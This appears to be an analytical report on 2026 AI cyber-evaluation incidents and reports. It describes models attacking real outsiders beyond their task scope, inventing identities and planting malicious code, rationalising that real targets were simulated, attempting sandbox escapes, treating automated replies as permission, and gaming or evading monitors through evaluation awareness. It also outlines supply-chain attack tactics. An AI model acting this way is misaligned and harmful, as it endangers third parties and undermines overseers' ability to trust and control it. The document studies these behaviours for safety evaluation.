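Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only made preparations. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 30%). These instructions appeared in a summary of earlier work, and a model might give more weight to the same words from a user.

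Mythos 5 was one of several models whose actions did not match their answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

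The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It also argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, which assumes that somebody had authorised this attack. In 12% of answers, it took the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June of that year.

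Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", partly because every invalid argument favoured continuing the attack. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person, so bad arguments would tend to support the wrong answer even if the model had no motive. A stronger test would use a case where believing a target was real helped the agent finish its task.

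Their other evidence is harder to explain as ordinary error. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't be the reason. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the agent had learned in 25 of these runs. It found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

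Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, covers all nine affected Mythos 5 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code. In its own incidents, by contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

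AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, so the two analyses are not completely independent. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR, whose review of Anthropic's incidents was due to last an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's conclusions will be especially important for Anthropic's incidents, because the company has so far been investigating its own models.

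### Mistake, bias or recklessness

An honest mistake partly explains the attacks, because Anthropic's models had false information about their network and cyber ranges do contain imitation websites and scripted characters. But an agent that was only mistaken should attack less often as the evidence that its targets are real gets stronger. Mythos 5 changed what it wrote and kept attacking until it could no longer reinterpret the evidence.

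Biased reasoning better explains both this and why the agent read the evidence differently from the fresh instances. The bias may not have been deliberate, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The term "reckless" fits Opus 4.7 best, but it also applies to Mythos 5, even taking that model's statements at face value. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when asked why it was proceeding. Even if the 5% estimate was sincere, that chance was too high for an action that could compromise anyone who installed the package.

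Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. A model might know that an attack is wrong but never consider this while it is working. In their replays, models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. The fading effect of Anthropic's scope reminders also fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the bad arguments Mythos 5 gave when it did consider whether an attack was wrong.

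### Possible causes in training

Researchers at AISI hypothesise that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. Anthropic, which has the training records, used a classifier and found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had been directly rewarding the habit. But most of the cases the classifier detected were minor, such as a model arguing that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, and these may have different causes from the severe ones.

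Many training tasks are simulated, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the website or application was simulated. It was right, but behaving badly in simulations is a dangerous habit for a model that can't reliably recognise them.

Anthropic has more direct evidence about a type of training it left out of the released Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, rewarding it only for accepting failure, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained version of the model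 a wider range of such tasks. That version's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

### How much weight to give a claim of simulation

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the claim that it was a simulation. It flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the agent had written about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. Evaluators could run a monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags.

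Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says that it is in a simulation. They note that models also say this in real use, citing an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for its internal traffic. The recommendation is sensible, but a model's claim to be in a simulation still deserves some weight when it is well founded, because an agent that correctly recognises a simulation may know that attacking a pretend company harms nobody.

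Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Evaluators can avoid much of that dispute by reporting which information changes what the model does. For example, a clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7, but proof that the company was real did not. Evaluators can use that result to write the next prompt without settling what the model believed.

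## Simulated tests of whether a model stays in scope

Replaying a transcript can show what would have stopped an agent that was already close to causing harm, but not how often a model would get that far. The incidents aren't a sound basis for estimating that rate either, because they involved a few models, often on faulty tasks, and some of the agents influenced one another. AISI was right to conclude only that the behaviour in its own incident was "possible, sustained, and new".

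Evaluators can rerun a simulation as often as they like to gather more data, whereas repeating a real incident would put outsiders at risk each time. In one common design, they give the model a hacking task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. The test environment includes simulated third parties, such as companies, code repositories and their volunteer maintainers. Evaluators then count the runs in which the model takes a harmful action.

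A language model called the auditor simulates the agent's environment. It writes the web pages, the error messages and the replies from people the agent tries to contact.

### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic built a capture-the-flag scenario of this kind to reproduce the worst behaviour from its own incidents and from AISI's July test. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored software package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5's successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

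In a separate scenario, the model gets a task in software engineering, data engineering or system administration instead of a hacking assignment. It can't finish the task without probing its simulated sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model | Severely harmful action, capture-the-flag scenario | 95% Wilson interval | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 15–28% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 21–35% | 70% |
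| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 16–29% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 32–47% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75–87% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8–18% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24–39% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26–41% | 0% |

The intervals, which assume 150 runs of each model, show that the gap between Mythos 5 and the others on the capture-the-flag task is too large to be due to chance. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much better only in comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 acted harmfully less often than either, in 22% of its runs, yet it attacked a real company in four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents. A fairly low rate in this simulation evidently doesn't mean that a model is safe to leave on an open internet connection.

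The sandbox results suggest that a model can start probing a boundary without being ordered to attack, although probing a sandbox is less serious than deceiving a stranger. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures. The models also rank differently on this test than on the capture-the-flag task. Opus 4.6 had one of the lowest rates of harmful behavior on the capture-the-flag task but tried to escape in more than half of its sandbox runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but acted harmfully in a third of its capture-the-flag runs. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that respects one kind of boundary will respect another.

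### A simplified attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic also recreated parts of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits simple enough that the result would depend on the model's willingness to use them, not its hacking skill. The model gets a task it can't complete honestly, because the only way to the flag is to attack a simulated package store and then a simulated Hugging Face. The instructions tell it that it is in a cyber evaluation and that exploiting an unrelated flaw does not count. It can also find a message board where other agents have left notes about the attack.

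None of the eight production models in the table attacked Hugging Face in any version of the scenario. A variant of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that variant in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a training reward in a way the developers did not intend.

The variant checks that the test works. Without it, eight zeros could have meant that the attack was too difficult or that models never found the message board. Its result also supports the idea that reward hacking in training can lead to this kind of attack. But because the variant was deliberately trained to misbehave, the result is little evidence of how much accidental reward hacking would cause such an attack.

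The production models' true attack rates could be above zero, even though no attacks were recorded. The variant's published interval, roughly 26% to 52%, matches the interval for 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of runs in one simulated hacking exercise and in none in another. Knowledge of the real attack can't explain why it held back in the second, because Anthropic released the model in June and the attack took place in July. It may have held back partly because it was told that an unrelated exploit would not count, which removed much of the reason to look for one. The second exercise doesn't explain why OpenAI's models attacked the real Hugging Face, because Anthropic tested only its own models and used notes on a message board as a weak substitute for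 hundreds of other agents working at the same time.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. Every action took place inside Petri, which uses language models to simulate the whole scenario. Anthropic's auditing software is related to Petri but more elaborate, so the two organisations' tests may share some flaws.

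In the scenarios, earlier attempts at a hard hacking challenge have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical attack. Astra picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. To win trust, it sometimes submitted harmless changes first or had other invented people voice support. In some runs, it also disputed accurate security reviews.

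The two published rates for this behaviour differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that AISI counted it in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI's own report, published on September 28, puts the rate of full supply-chain attacks at 29.2%, according to Constantin. AISI may have changed the scenarios or what it counted. The comparison with other models is more useful than either figure alone. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests.

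Clearer instructions made a large difference. When AISI edited the scope to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count in the system card fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. In the later report, AISI took the 10 scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks therefore depended on ambiguity about the scope, but a few happened even with the clearer wording. The true rate with that wording could be anywhere from about 3% to 19% on those 10 scenarios.

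Misunderstanding is a weak excuse even for the ambiguous runs, because a model that asks for permission has recognised that it may need it. OpenAI reports that Astra considered the scope in all of a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke an attack. It often tried to ask for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). The automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as a yes even after noting that no human had written it. That is an odd reply to a request for permission to attack somebody, and a clear refusal might have stopped many of the runs.

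Astra's justifications for going ahead with the attack included that it would do no harm, that no rule forbade it, and that no other route remained. Having no other route is a reason to report failure, but it has no bearing on whether the attack was allowed.

### OpenAI's opposite finding

OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Its own tests support this:

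| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy during hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

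OpenAI built the tests of auto-review and warnings after Astra had finished training, so they can't have been part of its training. The office-work figures come from runs without OpenAI's default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. With that policy, the figures are 8.0% and 3.0%, a smaller gap.

For the decoy test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in the software around them. Reaching that flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. Astra never tried to reach it, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol's 55.4% rate is at maximum reasoning effort; OpenAI gave 48% when it launched Astra.

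OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be right, because a model's tendencies depend on the situation. In several of OpenAI's tests, the model encounters a signal to stop, such as a refusal or an access error. AISI's original scenarios didn't specify whether the internet was allowed, and the system card counted almost no attacks by Astra once the instructions addressed internet use. Astra may have learned to obey stated limits without becoming equally good at inferring unstated ones.

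The decoy result doesn't quite fit this explanation, because nobody had explicitly told Astra to leave the decoy alone. But OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which may have taught Astra to respect the systems that run a test but not an open-source project elsewhere on the internet.

Skill could also widen the gap in AISI's results, because a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general.

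OpenAI's claim is also about the overall rate, which depends on how common each situation is. In its replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Suppose that a fraction s of each model's work resembled AISI's scenarios and the rest resembled those coding tasks. The percentage of tasks with serious misbehaviour would be

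- Astra: 0.063(1 − s) + 29.2s
- Sol: 0.135(1 − s) + 6.3s

The two are equal when s is about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If scenarios like AISI's were rarer than that, Astra would misbehave less often overall, despite being more than four times as likely to attack in them. This calculation is only an illustration because it counts a monitor's flag the same as a completed attack, and planting malicious code in public software could affect far more people than most of what the monitors flagged. On the coding tasks, Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so it did not improve in every respect.

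### From a simulated run to a real one

Models probably misbehave more often in these simulations than in real use. Anthropic warns that its auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would produce less of it. The company also doesn't know how often a deployed model meets an impossible task or unclear authorisation. If one hacking assignment in a thousand had no permitted solution, for example, and a model acted harmfully in 31% of those, it would act harmfully in about one of every 3,200 assignments.

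The July incident allows a rough check of the simulations. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs in AISI's connected test, compared with 82% in Anthropic's simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 3% of its runs in the connected test and completed an attack in 6.3% of its runs in AISI's simulation. Both simulated rates were higher, and Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models in Anthropic's simulation and the worst model overall in July. But the tasks and definitions differed, and the evaluators designed the simulations to reproduce incidents they already knew about, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

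Anthropic's tests before it released Mythos 5 rated the model about as well aligned as Mythos Preview and gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no in-scope solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has since added all three of its new scenarios to its standard pre-release tests, and plans to add runs of thousands of turns and tests with several agents.

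The capture-the-flag simulation may also miss differences between models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate in it, but they behaved differently when Anthropic replayed the transcripts of three real incidents from their decisive moments. Mythos 5.1 held back roughly 75% to 85% of the time in each incident, while Opus 5 ranged from nearly never to always. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely its simulations rank the models, because the results depend on the details of the auditor.

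A harder problem is that a model in a simulated test is right when it says its environment isn't real. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after saying that they were in a simulation. Some signs of simulation were fair evidence, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them.

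If models attack only what they correctly recognise as fake, the simulated attacks tell evaluators very little about real danger. The real incidents count against this comforting interpretation, because Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation too. For a model that never acts harmfully once it accepts that its surroundings are real, the rate that matters is

P(harm in a real setting) = P(says it is fake | it is real) × P(harm | says it is fake)

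Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls a simulation fake in 80% of runs, acts harmfully in 40% of those, and never acts harmfully when it thinks the setting is real. It then acts harmfully in 32% of simulated runs. If it mistakes a real setting for a fake one 5% of the time, it acts harmfully in 2% of real runs. Evaluators who want to apply a simulated result to the real world therefore need to measure how often the model makes that mistake, especially on long tasks where it is stuck. In Anthropic's test, the newer Claude models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to take severe actions when they did. The calculation doesn't work for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company that it had said was real.

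AISI had the same difficulty with Astra, which often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. OpenAI's system card says the results would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation. AISI was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by searching the chain of thought for remarks about a test, so they miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

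A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than it would in normal use, while one that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it sees no victim. Opus 5.5's suspicion of a test may be why it never attacked in the replays of AISI's incident. Evaluators need to record which kind of test the model thinks it is in, because a single awareness rate combines suspicions that have opposite effects.

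OpenAI found that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on the replayed coding tasks. Astra also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, because the reduction was slightly larger, at about 57%, when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had mentioned a test. Unwritten awareness might explain it, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought.

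Those replays were fairly realistic because they started from real conversations and work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each original with a simulated continuation and pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Realism is much harder to achieve when an auditor has to invent an entire internet, including the people on it.

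Apollo Research found much more awareness in its own tests of Astra, which mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. At a lower setting, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model's awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

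OpenAI also tracks a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Metagaming was especially common in the decoy test, where Astra mostly wondered whether its task was intentionally impossible. OpenAI suggests treating results affected by metagaming like results from a test the model saw during training. By that standard, Astra's 0% on the decoy is less impressive, although Sol also reasoned about how the decoy was built and still attacked in more than half of its runs.

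More realistic tests may not solve the problem. In April 2026, AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a real sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Anthropic expects auditing to get harder as models improve, partly because evaluators may be unable to convincingly simulate the consequences of more sophisticated actions.

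## How results are reported and how to read them

OpenAI and AISI published their findings on GPT-6 Astra in several documents between August and December 2026. Most of the tests measured only one thing, such as ability, unrequested behaviour or resistance to misuse. The easiest mistake for readers to make is to treat a result about one of these as evidence about another.

### What the parts of a system card measure

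OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra opens with seven safety claims, none of which follows from any other. For example, it claims that the model meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability, resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, is better aligned, and has a chain of thought that is harder to monitor.

In the card's jailbreak tests, OpenAI attacked the model directly, without the classifiers that surround it in production. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for forbidden cyber requests therefore measures only one layer of protection, the model's own refusals. Anyone who gets past that layer in the public product still has to get past the others, so the product should be harder to misuse than the figure suggests.

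The comparison with older models needs similar care, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models and so expected those models to do badly. It also took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the attackers it trained against.

Another test in the card is harsher because the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. If Astra had a 91.5% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts, it would withstand all ten only 41% of the time. A model's average refusal rate and its worst-case rate can therefore be very different even when both are correct.

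System cards also change after publication. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On September 22, it added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should give the date they read it. The card's scores for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI first released.

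AISI also separates its measurements. Its GPT-5.5 report assessed ability and safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its simulations of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in September and its Zero Energy results in December. Even together, these results do not show that Astra will take over a well-protected network without being asked. Nobody asked for the attacks in the simulations, but no real network was at risk, and on Zero Energy, Astra was told to attack.

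### Reading the Zero Energy report

Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity (endpoint protection). The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

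The agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but with no account on it. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, which it proves by recovering a stored form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the agents this objective and nothing else.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Leaving that run out gives a 95% Wilson interval of 74% to 100%, and counting it as a failure gives 65% to 99%. For GPT-6.2 Astra the interval is 76% to 100%. The two models' intervals overlap heavily either way, so the success rates can't show which model is better. Time and cost are more informative, because GPT-6.2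 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money that GPT-6 Astra did.

AISI found that the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier, undefended ranges had produced this behaviour. The behaviour is good evidence that the agents were doing original work and not just repeating attacks from their training data.

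AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The runs therefore don't measure how often a member of the public could get the released product to produce the same attack.

AISI's test also had no active defenders, human or AI, to investigate alerts or respond to the intrusion, though endpoint protection ran automatically. The attacks took hours, which would have given defenders time to notice them. If a security team had an independent 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, it would notice about 43% of attacks as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, 80% of attacks of that model's median length, and 99% of attacks of GPT-6 Astra's median length. A faster model would therefore be more dangerous to a defended company, as well as cheaper to run.

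Other evidence suggests that hiding from defenders is one of GPT-6 Astra's weaker skills. Irregular tested both models on short evasion tasks, and Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differed much more on almost everything else Irregular measured. Beating Zero Energy required little evasion.

The range's router was misconfigured, so the agents could reach protected internal services from their own machine. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with this extra access, so the mistake evidently did not make the range easy. But the result is weaker evidence of how the models would do in a complete attack from outside. If they would have got through the skipped stage half the time, for example, they would have completed only about half of their runs. Their chance of getting through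 could also have been close to 100%, and there is no way to tell from these runs.

Several smaller conditions made the range easier or less typical. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a real company. Those systems often give attackers a way in, so in this respect a real network might be easier to attack than Zero Energy.

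According to AISI, the models might also have done better with improved scaffolding, more tokens or human guidance. AISI did not test how useful the models would be to a human attacker.

The report therefore supports the claim that, with extra starting access and no filters, both models can take over a small, carefully built network that nobody is actively defending. It does not show that they could do so under other conditions. The NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which is reasonable even though the filters were off, because safeguards can fail.

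The result reveals almost nothing about willingness, because AISI told the models to attack.

### From test scores to a Critical rating

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical. On August 7, it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It then gathered three main kinds of evidence and concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level.

The first was a public benchmark, ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination because the benchmark uses known flaws, which the model could have learned about in training. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the benchmark.

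OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that became public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it. That isn't a whole number of tasks out of 20, so the score presumably averages repeated attempts. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. The fall from 100% to 39.0% isn't an exact measure of contamination, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

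OpenAI also ran assessments led by human experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

These assessments are the evidence most relevant to the first of the two alternative conditions for Critical, which concerns previously unknown flaws in many hardened real systems. One browser and one operating system alone would be weak evidence for "many". The September 1 announcement also omits the number of attempts and how much the experts guided the model, although the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and no particular score triggered it.

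Rating the model Critical was still defensible because underrating it could do more harm than overrating it. Too low a rating would mean releasing a dangerous model with weaker protections, while too high a rating would create unnecessary obstacles for defenders. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

A Critical rating describes what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating because it had also judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The rating and the release decision are separate judgments, so a reader can accept one and dispute the other.

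AISI's Zero Energy results came out three months later, so they were not part of OpenAI's reasoning. They fit the second condition for Critical better, because the agents had to devise and carry out an entire attack from a high-level goal. It is debatable whether the range counts as a "hardened target" without anyone defending it.

### Irregular's unsolved challenges

In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Irregular's Easy FrontierCyber challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI, working with the same model at about the same time, reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

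The two browser results show how this can happen. In Irregular's test, Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for that challenge, so the attack would not have compromised the browser in its ordinary configuration. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra's attack also escaped the sandbox. Irregular scored the model against a checkable goal in each challenge, while OpenAI's experts may have been looking for the most serious thing Astra could do. Such a search is more likely than a fixed set of challenges to find a rare success, but it is worse for estimating how often the model succeeds.

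Irregular's result is also consistent with the rating. The Critical threshold requires success against many hardened systems but not all, so a model could reach it and still fail every Elite challenge, some of which may have no solution.

The choice of task set affected Astra's score more than anything else in these reports. Besides its two ExploitBench scores, the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and 38% overall on FrontierCyber. All four figures come from about the same time. Depending on the test, it could be accurate to say that Astra "scores 100% on hacking tests" or that it "fails most hacking tests".

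The dates of the model and the software also affect how results compare. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of real products, so it could compare them fairly. It did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Zero Energy's software dated from before September, and OpenAI's rebuilt benchmark used flaws from the summer. If AISI's December result and Irregular's September result seem to disagree, differences in the model, the targets or the age of the software could explain it.

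### Five reports compared

The table sets out the conditions behind five of the results discussed so far. Only the first two mainly measure capability.

| Report | Objective | Network condition | Filters | Scope wording | Runs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | Take control of a research network | Simulated company network | Cyber safeguards off | Objective only, with no route suggested | 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 completed for GPT-6 Astra | Both models can take over a small, well-built network without active defenders |
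| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on a real product | Current products in a test set-up | Not stated | One checkable goal per challenge | 226 challenges | GPT-6 Astra can exploit some current products, but solved no Elite challenge |
| AISI, July incident | Retrieve a flag from simulated networks | Live internet | Cyber classifiers off | Permitted networks listed, no rules for internet use | 122 | Some models attack outsiders while pursuing an assigned target |
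| AISI, supply-chain simulation | Solve a hard hacking challenge | Simulated internet | Cyber classifiers off | Unclear about the internet, then explicit | 499 unclear, 500 explicit | GPT-6 Astra attacks simulated outsiders much more often when the scope is unclear |
| OpenAI, jailbreak tests | Obtain forbidden help | No target network | Classifiers off, refusal training on | Does not apply | A fixed set of prompts | GPT-6 Astra refuses more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol |

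Filters were off in at least four of the five tests, but for different reasons. AISI removed them on Zero Energy so they wouldn't hide the models' ability, and in the supply-chain simulation to see what Astra would attempt. OpenAI removed them in its jailbreak tests to isolate the model's own refusals. So readers can't tell what a test measured from the words "safeguards disabled" alone.

The network conditions also changed over time, because AISI adopted tighter rules between the July runs and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Those rules were in place by October.

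### Two common misreadings

A result with the filters off does not describe the product people use. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network, but this does not show that any subscriber could have it carry out the same attack. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI limited the public version to defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems and blocked advanced uses such as creating exploits, Android Central reported. Someone might still get around those limits, but AISI's test did not measure how often.

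Some results fall between the two. OpenAI's published exploit-building scores for Astra reflect the access that customers have through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. The scores give a fair idea of what approved customers can do, but they are a poor guide to what other users can do.

Headlines can also mislead. The headline on Constantin's article said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the range in five hours, but that was the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median time was about three times as long.

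An incident shouldn't be dismissed just because the filters were off, but the test conditions do limit what it shows. AISI points out in its report on the July incident that developers don't offer these models to the public under its combination of test conditions, so the incident is a poor basis for estimating how often a public model attacks strangers.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer, who was a real person. The cyber classifier was switched off, but the model's alignment training was still in place. The classifier blocks an attack only after the model has chosen it, so switching it off doesn't explain why the model chose to do these things.

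A model's behaviour without safeguards matters even if no customer ever has access to it in that form, because developers and evaluators regularly use models that way. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running its agents without its production safeguards. It later tested those safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. If so, customers using the protected product faced much less risk than the attack might suggest, but Hugging Face did not have that protection.

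OpenAI also took the attack seriously, and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its systems. It now treats unauthorised action by a model as a possible cause of serious harm, separate from misuse by people, both in its own development work and in public releases.

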